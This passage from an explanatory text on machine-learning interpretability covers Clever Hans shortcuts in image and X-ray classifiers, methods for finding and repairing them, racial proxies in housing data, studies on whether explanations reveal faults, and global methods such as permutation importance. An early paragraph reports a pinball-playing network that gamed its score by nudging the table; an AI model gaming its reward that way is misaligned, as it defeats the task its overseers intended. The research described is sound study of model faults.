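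Four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so the tag cannot explain the whole score. The model also used hurdles and other objects from riding competitions. It recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. Many of these signals are less arbitrary than a tag; boats, for example, are usually on water. Whether they count as faults depends on whether the model will have to recognise objects without them, such as a boat in a dry dock.

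The same study also describes a fault that did not come from a dataset. A neural network had learned to play a video pinball game extremely well, but its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. The network was nudging the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch and scored indefinitely. This worked well for maximising the score, but a real pinball machine would have ended the game in response to the nudging.

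### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a small sample may not contain the spurious signal. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps so that a person only has to look at a few from each group.

SpRAy first computes an LRP heatmap for every picture of interest and shrinks the heatmaps to a common size. It then measures how similar they are to each other. Delzer and Bender give one common formula for the similarity of heatmaps i and j:

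sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical heatmaps and falls towards 0 as they diverge, at a rate that depends on σ. SpRAy puts the similarities in a matrix S and calculates L = I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix and D contains the row totals of S. The eigenvalues of L indicate how many groups the heatmaps form.

Suppose heatmaps A and B have a similarity of 0.9, as do C and D, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.05. With each heatmap's similarity to itself set to 0, every row of S adds up to 1, and the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0.2, 1.9 and 1.9. The large jump after the second value indicates two groups. The eigenvector for 0.2 has one sign for A and B and the opposite sign for C and D, so it also shows which heatmaps belong to each group.

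SpRAy sorted the heatmaps for the horse pictures into four groups. One group highlighted horses and riders, and another highlighted hurdles and similar objects. The other two both highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. They were separate because SpRAy groups heatmaps by where the highlighted areas are, so a tag that appeared in a different place each time might not form a group.

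SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network needed square pictures, so software filled in the edges by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually produced a strip of plain blue sky, which the network had learned to use. Changing the filling method strongly affected the network's predictions.

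*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted SpRAy to larger datasets by plotting the results on a two-dimensional map, where a person can look for unusual clusters. Delzer and Bender point out that one can also group attributions from deeper layers of a network, where features that overlap in the picture, such as a texture and a colour tint, may be easier to separate. In their tests, though, SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or very few pictures lacked the spurious signal. A person still has to decide what each group means and whether it is a problem.

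### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

Zech and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two US hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could therefore do well just by recognising where an X-ray came from. According to Delzer and Bender, the model relied on markers in the images that differed between hospitals rather than on signs of disease in the lungs.

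The confirming test used X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Zech and colleagues measured the probability that the model gives a patient with pneumonia a higher score than one without. That probability was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two original systems and 0.815 on those from Indiana. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would alone have achieved 0.861 on the X-rays from the original two systems.

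The problem was worse early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when there were few X-rays of patients with the disease. Many developers took the positive cases from one collection and the negative cases from another. Joseph Janizek, who led an audit of such models with Alex DeGrave, calls this "worst-case confounding" in an article by Healthcare in Europe. Any difference between the collections, such as the style of the lettering, then separates the positive cases from the negative ones perfectly.

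DeGrave, Janizek and Lee published the audit in 2021. The models did very well on held-out X-rays from the same collections and much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Attributions highlighted text markers and image edges as well as the lungs. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the audit was prompted by a suspicion that the models used arrows and other medically irrelevant features.

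DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a good result at another hospital does not rule out a fault, because the same spurious signal may exist there. For example, if hospitals everywhere use portable machines for their sickest patients, a model that recognises portable machines may do well at all of them. Attributions could reveal a fault that these outside tests miss. The tests are still useful because they can reveal a drop in performance that nobody would have predicted from the heatmaps.

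### Faults inherited from a shared model

Developers with little data often start from a foundation model, which someone else has trained on a very large dataset. The model turns each picture into a list of numbers called a representation, and the developers train a small classifier on those numbers. Foundation models typically learn without labels for any particular task, which is called unsupervised learning. A fault in a foundation model can affect every classifier that uses it.

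Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues extended the search for Clever Hans predictors to unsupervised models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024 preprint). They describe their work as the first to show the effect in unsupervised learning, although *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found it in anomaly detection, one branch of the field. Every model in the 2020 study relied on irrelevant features in at least some cases. The 2024 paper was later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, but the figures here come from the preprint.

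An unsupervised model has no predicted class to explain, so Kauffmann and colleagues explained why it represents two pictures as similar. Their method, BiLRP, measures similarity by multiplying the two representations number by number and adding up the products. It then uses LRP to divide each product among pairs of features, one from each picture. Suppose the pictures are X-rays, and one number is 2 for the first (1.5 from a text label and 0.5 from the lungs) and 3 for the second (2 from the label and 1 from the lungs). The product is 6, of which the two labels together account for 1.5 × 2 = 3, the two pairs of lungs for 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and pairings of a label with lungs for the remaining 2.5.

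Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, and found that the similarity it computed between X-rays of COVID-19 patients came largely from text annotations that appeared in both images. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over patients with and without the disease. But all its false positives were X-rays from the collection that also supplied the COVID-19 cases, where it wrongly flagged 40% of the healthy patients. The researchers could see this in the error rates because they knew where each X-ray came from, but BiLRP did not need that information to show the model's reliance on annotations.

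CLIP, the general model that PubMedCLIP is based on, also relied on text. It treated pictures of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. Kauffmann and colleagues confirmed the weakness by adding the logo to every truck picture. They fixed it by removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to text.

The researchers found a different fault in two models that detect manufacturing defects by comparing products with flawless examples. D2Neighbors compares pixels, while PatchCore compares features from a neural network. Attributions for D2Neighbors showed that it relied partly on fine grain in the background. To test this, they shrank the photographs with better software, which smooths out the grain. The share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the picture quality improved. Blurring the input solved most of the problem.

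| Model | Original conditions | Changed conditions | Changed conditions after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, types of truck (accuracy) | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| D2Neighbors, defects (F1 score) | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, defects (F1 score) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The F1 score combines missed defects and false alarms, and is 1 for a perfect detector. These are good results for fairly simple repairs. But the researchers tested each repair with the same change that had exposed the fault, so we can't tell from these figures how well the models would work under other changes, such as different lighting.

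### Repairing a network

Deleting a word from a text classifier is easy, but an image network has no separate watermark input to delete. Developers can crop or paint over the watermark in every picture and retrain the network, if they have time and the watermark is easy to find. Otherwise, they can change the network itself in several ways.

A method called P-ClArC uses pictures with and without the watermark to find a direction v in the network's internal numbers that corresponds to it. It then replaces the internal numbers a of every picture with

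a − v × [v · (a − z)]

where v has length 1 and z is the average for pictures without the watermark. If a picture has the internal numbers 3 and 5, only the second number reflects the watermark, and its average without a watermark is 1, the corrected numbers are 3 and 1. This works well when the watermark has a direction of its own. If the same direction also carries useful information, P-ClArC removes that too.

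Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) instead adds training pictures, made by slightly altering existing ones so that the model's prediction changes. If altering a watermark changes the prediction from "smiling" to "not smiling" while the face stays the same, the new picture keeps the label "smiling", and retraining on it teaches the model that the watermark does not matter.

Delzer and Bender compared these and three other methods on small image datasets with very strong spurious signals. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others, and CFKD was the most consistent. Bender also led the work that introduced CFKD, so a comparison by another group would be useful. Most methods needed someone to label which pictures contained the spurious signal, and SpRAy was often not accurate enough to supply those labels. The datasets had so few pictures without the signal that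 it was hard to tell which settings worked best.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, use attributions to decide which layer to edit. They apply integrated gradients with the flawed picture as the reference and a cleaned copy as the input. Each layer's contributions add up to the same change in the prediction, so the layers can be compared. They then edit the layer where they expect the greatest reduction in the fault, and report good results with as few as one cleaned picture. Pahde et al. (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, also report finding and reducing spurious signals in four medical datasets with several types of network.

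### Race in the Boston Housing data

A model can also be a problem because it has learned exactly what is in its data. The Boston Housing dataset, which Carmichael and Scheirer used in their tests of LIME, describes 506 areas in and around Boston in 1970. Harrison and Rubinfeld compiled it for a 1978 study of how much people would pay for clean air, and it later became a standard exercise for students of machine learning. One of its features, called B, is

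B = 1000 × (share of Black residents − 0.63)²

The share is a fraction between 0 and 1. B falls from 396.9 to 0 as the share rises from 0 to 0.63, then rises to 136.9 as the share reaches 1.

| Share of Black residents | B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 396.9 |
| 26% | 136.9 |
| 63% | 0 |
| 100% | 136.9 |

An attribution can reveal that a model uses B, which is a good reason to look up what B means. But it cannot show whether a larger share of Black residents raises or lowers the predicted price. If a model adds a fixed amount for every unit of B, its predicted price falls as the share rises towards 63% and rises after that. A positive contribution from B means only that B is higher than in the reference. For values below 136.9, even the share itself is uncertain, because shares on either side of 63% can give the same B, as 26% and 100% do, and no explanation method can recover the original share from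 B alone.

The maintainers of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, removed the dataset in version 1.2. They object in their documentation that B was built on the assumption that racial self-segregation raised house prices, and that the original study did not adequately support this assumption. An attribution can point to the feature, but this criticism required research into where the feature came from.

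It is easier to see whether a racial share raises or lowers a model's price estimate when the dataset records that share directly. In *Which Neighbours Affected House Prices in the ’90s?*, Baniecki and Polakowski modelled median house prices in more than 22,000 US regions with data from the 1990 census. Their model sorts regions into cheap and expensive ones with a random forest, then estimates the price with a small decision tree. In the decision trees, the share of households headed by a Black person and the share of Asian and Pacific Islander residents move the estimated price in opposite directions. They leave open whether this is correlation or causation.

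Such a model might be quite accurate about prices in 1990, including the effects of discrimination on them. Testing it on more data from 1990 would not reveal a fault. But using it today, for example to value homes for mortgages, would carry past discrimination into new decisions.

### Proxies

Deleting the racial shares from a dataset does not necessarily solve the problem, because other features can act as proxies for race. A proxy is a feature that carries information about another feature, as a neighbourhood can about race. For example, in a city with 100 homes in the South and 100 in the North, a model could subtract 50,000 euros from the price of every home in the South without using the owner's race.

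| | Homes in the South | Homes in the North | Average effect of location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black owners | 80 | 10 | −44,000 |
| Other owners | 20 | 90 | −9,000 |

Location lowers the predictions for Black owners by about 35,000 euros more on average. Race does not appear in any attribution because it is not an input. If race were an input that the model ignored, its Shapley value would be exactly zero by the dummy property. Both attributions would describe the model correctly, but an auditor who looked only for race would miss the disparity.

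Shapley values that account for correlations between features give a different answer. If we know only that an owner is Black, we expect a location effect of −44,000 rather than the city-wide average of −25,000. For a Black owner in the South, these Shapley values therefore assign about −10,000 to race and about −15,000 to location. They reveal the disparity, but they can also make the model seem to use race directly, the same mistake as in Rudin's example of the re-arrest model.

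A more direct check is to compare average predictions for the two groups, as in the table. Another is to train a second model to predict race from the remaining features. If it succeeds, those features contain a proxy, and attributions for the second model can help identify the proxy. Both checks require data on race, at least for a sample, so an organisation that never collects it will find it harder to notice the problem.

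Finding a proxy does not settle what to do about it. Prices in the South might be lower because it is far from the city centre, because of past discrimination, or both. Deleting location would make the model less accurate for everyone, and other features, such as the age of the building, might partly take its place as a proxy.

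## Testing whether explanations reveal faults

The horse tag and newsgroup header cases show that explanations can reveal a fault, but not how often they do. Few people publish cases where an explanation failed to reveal a fault, so ten published successes could come from twelve faulty models or from a thousand.

To calculate a detection rate, researchers need to know which models are faulty, and the surest way is to create the fault themselves. For the price estimator, they could edit the training data so that all the most expensive listings come from one agency, then train one model on the edited data and another on the original data. They would then change the agency on other listings to verify that the first model relies on it and the second does not. After confirming this, they would compute explanations for both models and test whether the explanations reveal the faulty model, or whether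 people can identify it by reading them.

### Misses and false alarms

A test has to count both misses, where a faulty model's explanations raise no suspicion, and false alarms, where a sound model's explanations suggest a fault. If it counted only misses, a method that raised suspicion about every model would get a perfect score.

Suppose a method flags 70% of faulty models and 40% of sound ones, and one model in ten is faulty. Out of 100 models, it flags 7 of the 10 faulty ones and 36 of the 90 sound ones, so only 7 of the 43 flagged models have a fault. An auditor can rule out the 36 false alarms by changing inputs and running the models again, though this takes time. The three faulty models that the method misses are a worse problem because nobody has a reason to look at them again.

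### Hospital tags, stripes and blur

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the most thorough tests of this kind. The researchers used hand X-rays from five age groups, knee X-rays with five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted three signals in the images: a hospital tag and a pattern of vertical stripes, which are easy to see, and a blurred background, which is not. Each signal marked a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to the images of children who had not reached puberty.

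To check whether a model relied on a signal, the researchers took images that lacked the signal and that the model did not assign to the marked class. They added the signal and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They classified a model as faulty if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

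They tested three types of explanation:

- Feature attributions came from the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.
- Concept activation measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user chooses. The user of TCAV, the method they tested, supplies example images of the concept, such as X-rays with a hospital tag. TCAV finds a direction in the network's internal numbers that separates these images from others, and calculates the slope of the class score in that direction.
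- Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. It uses influence functions, which estimate how the error on a test image would change if a training image counted for more.

Adebayo and colleagues compared attributions using a visual similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The "ideal map" in the table highlights only the planted signal, so a faulty model's map should resemble it and a sound model's should not.

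| Hand X-rays | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: faulty model's map and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: sound model's map and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: faulty model's map and ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| No tag in the image: faulty and sound models' maps | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

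All four methods highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but none reliably highlighted the blur. The second row suggests false alarms, since the maps partly highlighted the tag even for models that ignored it. The result was worse for the dog photographs, where the gradient maps of sound models resembled the ideal map slightly more than those of faulty models did (0.76 against 0.71). A highlighted tag was therefore almost no help in telling whether the model relied on it.

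The last row represents a user who does not know about the tag and looks only at images without one. A high value means that the faulty model's maps look normal. The values are low for three of the methods, so the maps did change, but a map of an image without a tag cannot highlight one. Two sound models might also give rather different maps, and without comparing such models, it is hard to say how suspicious a value of 0.37 is.

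TCAV detected the tag and the stripes if the user tested for them, but not the blur. It also gave fewer false alarms. If the user tested only medically meaningful concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, the scores for faulty and sound models looked alike. Similarly, training point ranking placed more tagged images at the top of the list for a faulty model only if the user had chosen a tagged test image.

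### What people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only one of the two groups in the study knew about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

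| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had a warning and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. But among people without a warning, those who used SmoothGrad or TCAV gave a median answer of 4 for the sound model and 3 for the faulty one, whereas people without explanations gave both models a 4. An answer of 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant was unsure about the faulty model. That doubt could prompt a careful organisation to run further tests, but it would not stop a hospital from using the model.

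### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) got a more favourable result with a test that didn't involve people. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, they trained a classifier to judge from an explanation whether it came from a faulty or a sound model. An explanation method's score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from new models, where guessing would give 50%.

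The planted signals were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise across the whole image. For each signal, the researchers trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each.

| Dataset and type of explanation | Square | Stripe | Noise |
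|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites: integrated gradients | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| dSprites: influential training images | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% |
| dSprites: concepts | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes: integrated gradients | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| 3dshapes: influential training images | 67.5% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| 3dshapes: concepts | 59.5% | 72.0% | 56.9% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even when the heatmaps came from images that had no planted signal and belonged to an unaffected class. Cardozo and colleagues see nothing in these heatmaps that would alert a person. The classifier must have used subtle traces that the fault left elsewhere in the network's behaviour.

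The two results are compatible because Adebayo's unwarned participants had never seen a model with the planted fault, while Cardozo's classifier had been trained on 70 of them. An auditor with a single hospital model has no such collection. Cardozo and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each signal, so we cannot tell from their scores whether a classifier trained on models that rely on stripes would recognise a model that relies on a tag.

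They do have a good objection to the similarity scores. In a simple test with artificial explanations, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 out of 1 for resemblance to the ideal map. Their classifier was 51.2% accurate on the same heatmaps, about the same as guessing. Scores like those in the X-ray table are therefore more useful for comparing a faulty model with a sound one than for measuring how well a method works.

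### Looking for the fault in the training images

A missing watermark may cause a wrong prediction on a test image, but an attribution for that image cannot highlight a watermark that isn't there. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) highlight parts of the training images instead.

Their method uses the fact that each image pushes the network's weights in a certain direction during training. If a training image and a test image push in similar directions, learning from the first also reduces the error on the second. The method measures this as

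influence = cos(g_train, g_test)

where each g is the list of slopes of the error on that image, with one slope for every weight in the network. The influence is 1 if the two directions are the same and −1 if they are opposite. After ranking the training images by influence, the method calculates how much each pixel of a training image affects its influence, and displays the result as a heatmap.

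To test a new explanation method, Bacha and George trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows, with a red square in the corner of training images of sheep. The test images had no square, and the network often labelled sheep as cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, so it gave no hint of the problem. The new method identified images of sheep with the red square as the most influential training images, and its heatmap highlighted the square.

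The heatmaps were also checked on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, by training a network for one extra step on part of a training image. Keeping the 20% of pixels with the most influence reduced the error on the test image by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% increased it by 0.083. The heatmaps therefore identify pixels that matter for learning.

The evidence that the method reveals faults is weaker. It consists of one illustrated case, the red square, with no count of misses or false alarms and no test with users. Anyone who looked at a few training images of sheep would have noticed the square without a heatmap. The method would be more valuable in a large dataset where only some images contain the signal, because a developer could use the ranking to choose which ones to inspect.

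### Confirming shortcuts in text

With text, researchers can write a suspected signal as an exact rule and test it by editing sentences. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this for classifiers such as the older language models BERT and RoBERTa. One of its tasks uses MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high with the word "never" as without it, so a classifier could use the word as a shortcut and ignore what the sentences mean.

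UNMASK works in four steps:

1. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. A comparison of predictions keeps the patterns that seem to mislead the classifier when the correct label is a different one.
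4. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the shortcut is confirmed.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten suspected shortcuts in MNLI and confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. They did not confirm the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second for either model, although its odds ratio was 10.01. A strong association in the data therefore does not prove that a model uses it. The correct label had stayed the same in 94 of the 100 rewritten texts that were checked.

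The method found no shortcuts in classifiers of film reviews. It tested 13 words and phrases strongly associated with positive or negative reviews, and removing them hardly changed the predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to recognise. But the result does not mean that the classifier ignores these words, because the rewriting has to preserve the opinion and may replace a deleted positive word with another.

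The confirmed shortcuts also helped with repairs. HANS is a test set designed to expose reliance on words shared by the two sentences, and the best repair raised BERT's accuracy on it from 52.4% to 65.0%.

UNMASK's success is good evidence that intervention can confirm a suspected fault, however the suspicion arose. It is not evidence that feature attributions find faults, because UNMASK does not use them. Its main limitation is that it can test only patterns that someone can express as code, which excludes a biased tone or topic. An edit may also change more than the intended pattern, so the measured effect can be too large.

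### Do more correct explanations help people?

Much of the research on explanation methods tries to make them more faithful. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether greater faithfulness helps the people who read the explanations. They showed 200 participants wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each line had a peak or a valley added at a random position, and this addition alone determined the class. The rest of the line also went up and down, so the important part was hard to spot without help.

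A heatmap highlighted either exactly the right part of the line or a section shifted to one side that overlapped the right part by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the AI's decisions for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | Participants who described the rule correctly |
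|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% faithfulness than at 100%, but it was not meaningfully different at 55% than at 70%. The study was too small to tell whether 85% is worse than 100%. A slightly higher faithfulness score may therefore make no difference to users, particularly if the explanations are poor to begin with.

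Even perfect heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 got at least 80% of their predictions right, while many others did little better than guessing. Only 12 of the 23 could describe the rule. Participants also overestimated their own understanding. Among those who saw the 70% and 55% heatmaps, about four in ten said they understood how the AI worked, although their predictions were close to chance.

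The task was artificial, and Baer and colleagues did not include a group without heatmaps or an AI with a fault. Still, people have to understand roughly what a model does before they can notice that it is doing the wrong thing, and a perfect explanation of a very simple rule often did not give them that understanding.

### When explanations disagree

Users often have several explanations of the same prediction, and Krishna and colleagues found low agreement between the six methods they compared. Their paper *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) studied how data scientists deal with this. The team first interviewed data scientists about what counts as a disagreement, then turned the answers into measures such as the share of top features that two explanations have in common.

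Explanations of the apartment model can disagree seriously by this standard. The gradient is +3 for the area, +60 for the park and −30 for the cat ban, so the park and the ban are largest in magnitude. The Shapley values are −60, +70 and −20, so the park and the area are largest. Both explanations are correct, but they measure different things, so they share only one of their top two features and give the area opposite signs.

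In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. Most used rules of thumb, such as preferring the method with the better theory, the method they knew best or the explanation that matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is a particularly bad habit when looking for faults. A developer does not expect a model to rely on a hospital tag, and so may discard the explanation that reveals the tag in favour of a more plausible one. It would be better to work out what each method measures and to test the disputed feature directly.

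A model's owner can also make explanations misleading on purpose, so an auditor should not accept an innocent-looking explanation as proof that the model is sound.

### The case for readable models

Rudin would avoid these problems by using readable models. She argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, and she also points out that saliency maps can look nearly the same for different classes. In her example, the map meant to explain why a photograph is classified as a Siberian husky closely resembles the map for a transverse flute.

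She also argues that if many models fit a dataset about equally well, there is a fair chance that at least one is simple enough to read. She accepts that finding it can take considerable computation and expert knowledge, but thinks the effort is worthwhile when someone could lose their health or freedom because of a mistake. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well.

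*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known fault that a readable model has exposed. The model was trained to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. It was a generalised additive model with some interactions between pairs of features, so doctors could inspect each term's effect on a graph. The fault was a term that lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma.

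Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they often went straight to intensive care and the treatment was so effective. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive. Held-out data would have contained the same pattern, so testing the model on it would not have revealed the fault.

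No post-hoc method was involved in this case, although people sometimes cite it as a success for explainable AI in general. An attribution could have revealed the same fault in a black box, since asthma is a named feature and a doctor would be surprised to see it lower the risk, but only if someone had examined the prediction for a patient with asthma. Anyone who read through the readable model could see the asthma term without choosing a patient to examine. This is an advantage when the fault is unknown, which is the situation in which Adebayo's participants did badly.

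The advantage is greatest for tables with meaningful columns. A list of the effects of individual pixels in an X-ray would be useless to a doctor. Rudin and her collaborators have designed image networks that explain a prediction by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training images. These comparisons can be much easier to follow, but a person might still overlook a blurred background in them, just as they might in a heatmap.

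### An experiment with New York apartments

Rudin's argument also assumes that people who can read a model will notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, 3,800 participants used a linear regression to help them estimate apartment prices on Manhattan's Upper West Side.

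The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. One group had no model. The other four had a model with either two or eight features, and saw either its predictions alone or its coefficients as well. All four versions gave the same rounded predictions for every apartment, so any difference between those four groups had to come from how the model was presented.

Participants first practised on ten apartments, learning the true price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and made their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's estimates for them were much too high.

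People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so the model was readable in that sense. But they did not follow its predictions significantly more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. On the two unusual apartments, people who saw the coefficients were less likely to correct the model's mistake than people who saw only its predictions. The second experiment replaced New York prices with typical American ones and had much the same results.

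Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who could see the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than such participants had in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants read in a note that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared. Both results fit information overload, as does a later analysis of the first two experiments, in which people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices.

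A defender of readable models can reply that this tested the wrong skill. The participants were ordinary people judging one apartment at a time, while the doctors in the asthma case were experts reviewing the whole model before anyone used it. The regression also gave bad estimates for two odd apartments but had no spurious feature to discover, so it was not faulty in the same sense as the asthma model. The experiment does not favour post-hoc explanations either, since no group received any, and an attribution would have given people about as many numbers to read.

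Critics of the sharp division between readable and black-box models can instead conclude that people who are able to inspect a model may still not look at the right part of it. Biecek and Samek's warning about linear models with ten parameters seems reasonable, since eight coefficients were already too many for some purposes. Asking people to make their own estimate first and automatically flagging unusual cases are simple precautions for either kind of model, and the New York experiments give some evidence that both help.

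## Extracting knowledge that a model has learned from data

When an auditor finds that a price model relies on an unexpected feature, it is usually bad news. For someone who wants to learn about the housing market, the same finding could be a discovery, provided that the pattern also exists outside the model. A researcher who wants to know how the size of a home affects its price might proceed as follows:

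1. Train a model on past sales and check its accuracy on held-out data. A model that predicts prices badly has probably learned little worth extracting.
2. Summarise what the model learned over many homes. A plot might show that an extra square metre adds 3,000 euros to a small home but only 1,000 to a home of more than 120 square metres.
3. Form a hypothesis about the market that could turn out to be false, for instance that buyers care less about extra space once everyone in the family has a bedroom.
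4. Test the hypothesis without the model, for example by comparing what families and single buyers paid for large homes.

Explanation methods supply the summary. Most of the attributions so far were local, whereas this work needs global methods.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, but it works for any model. One shuffles the values of a single feature, so that each apartment gets the floor area of another, and measures how much the model's error grows. The shuffled areas are still realistic, but they no longer carry any information about the price. The lecture slides *Permutation Feature Importance (PFI)* average the result over m shuffles:

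importance = (1/m) × Σ (error after shuffling − original error)

Suppose four apartments sold for prices that each differ by 10 from the predictions of the usual apartment model, in thousands of euros:

| Apartment | Actual price | Prediction | Area after shuffling | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m², no park, cats allowed | 230 | 220 | 70 | 310 |
| 50 m², park, cats banned | 290 | 300 | 80 | 390 |
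| 70 m², no park, cats allowed | 320 | 310 | 40 | 220 |
| 80 m², park, cats allowed | 410 | 420 | 50 | 330 |

The average error rises from 10 to 90, so this shuffle gives the area an importance of 80. Swapping the park values between the first two apartments, and between the last two, raises the error to 65, which gives an importance of 55. Moving the cat ban from the second apartment to the fourth raises the error to 20, which gives an importance of 10. Other shuffles would give somewhat different numbers, so one averages over several.

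*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) divides the two errors instead of subtracting them. The ratios here are 9 for the area, 6.5 for the park and 2 for the cat ban. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature. The ratio can fall below 1 if the model has a relationship backwards, for instance if it treats a park as a disadvantage when buyers pay extra for one.

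Permutation importance does not show the direction of an effect, so we cannot tell from an importance of 80 for floor area whether larger apartments cost more. The ranking of features can also change with the measure of error. Scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* gives an example in which several measures rank the features in roughly the same order, but warns that this is not guaranteed, especially when one class is much rarer than another.

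Even a simple ranking of features by importance can be useful. In *Goals of Interpretability*, Molnar describes a competition to predict water supply in which the most important feature was the snow in the surrounding mountains. He looked for other sources of snow data and worked on that feature, which helped improve the model. The improvement was some evidence that the ranking had identified a feature worth working on.

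### Partial dependence

A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one feature changes. Jerome Friedman introduced the method in 2001. To plot the effect of floor area, one chooses a series of areas, such as 40, 60 and 80 square metres. One then gives every home in the data an area of 40, leaves its other features alone, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for each area gives the points of a curve:

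PD(q) = (1/n) × Σ f(q, other features of home i)

Here f is the model, q is the chosen area, and the sum runs over all n homes.

For the four apartments above, the average prediction is 320 if all allow cats and 300 if all ban them. The partial dependence estimate of a ban's effect is therefore −20. This is the average of −10 for the two apartments without a park and −30 for the two with one, so the plot hides the interaction between parks and cat bans. Individual conditional expectation curves, which show a separate line for each apartment, would reveal it.

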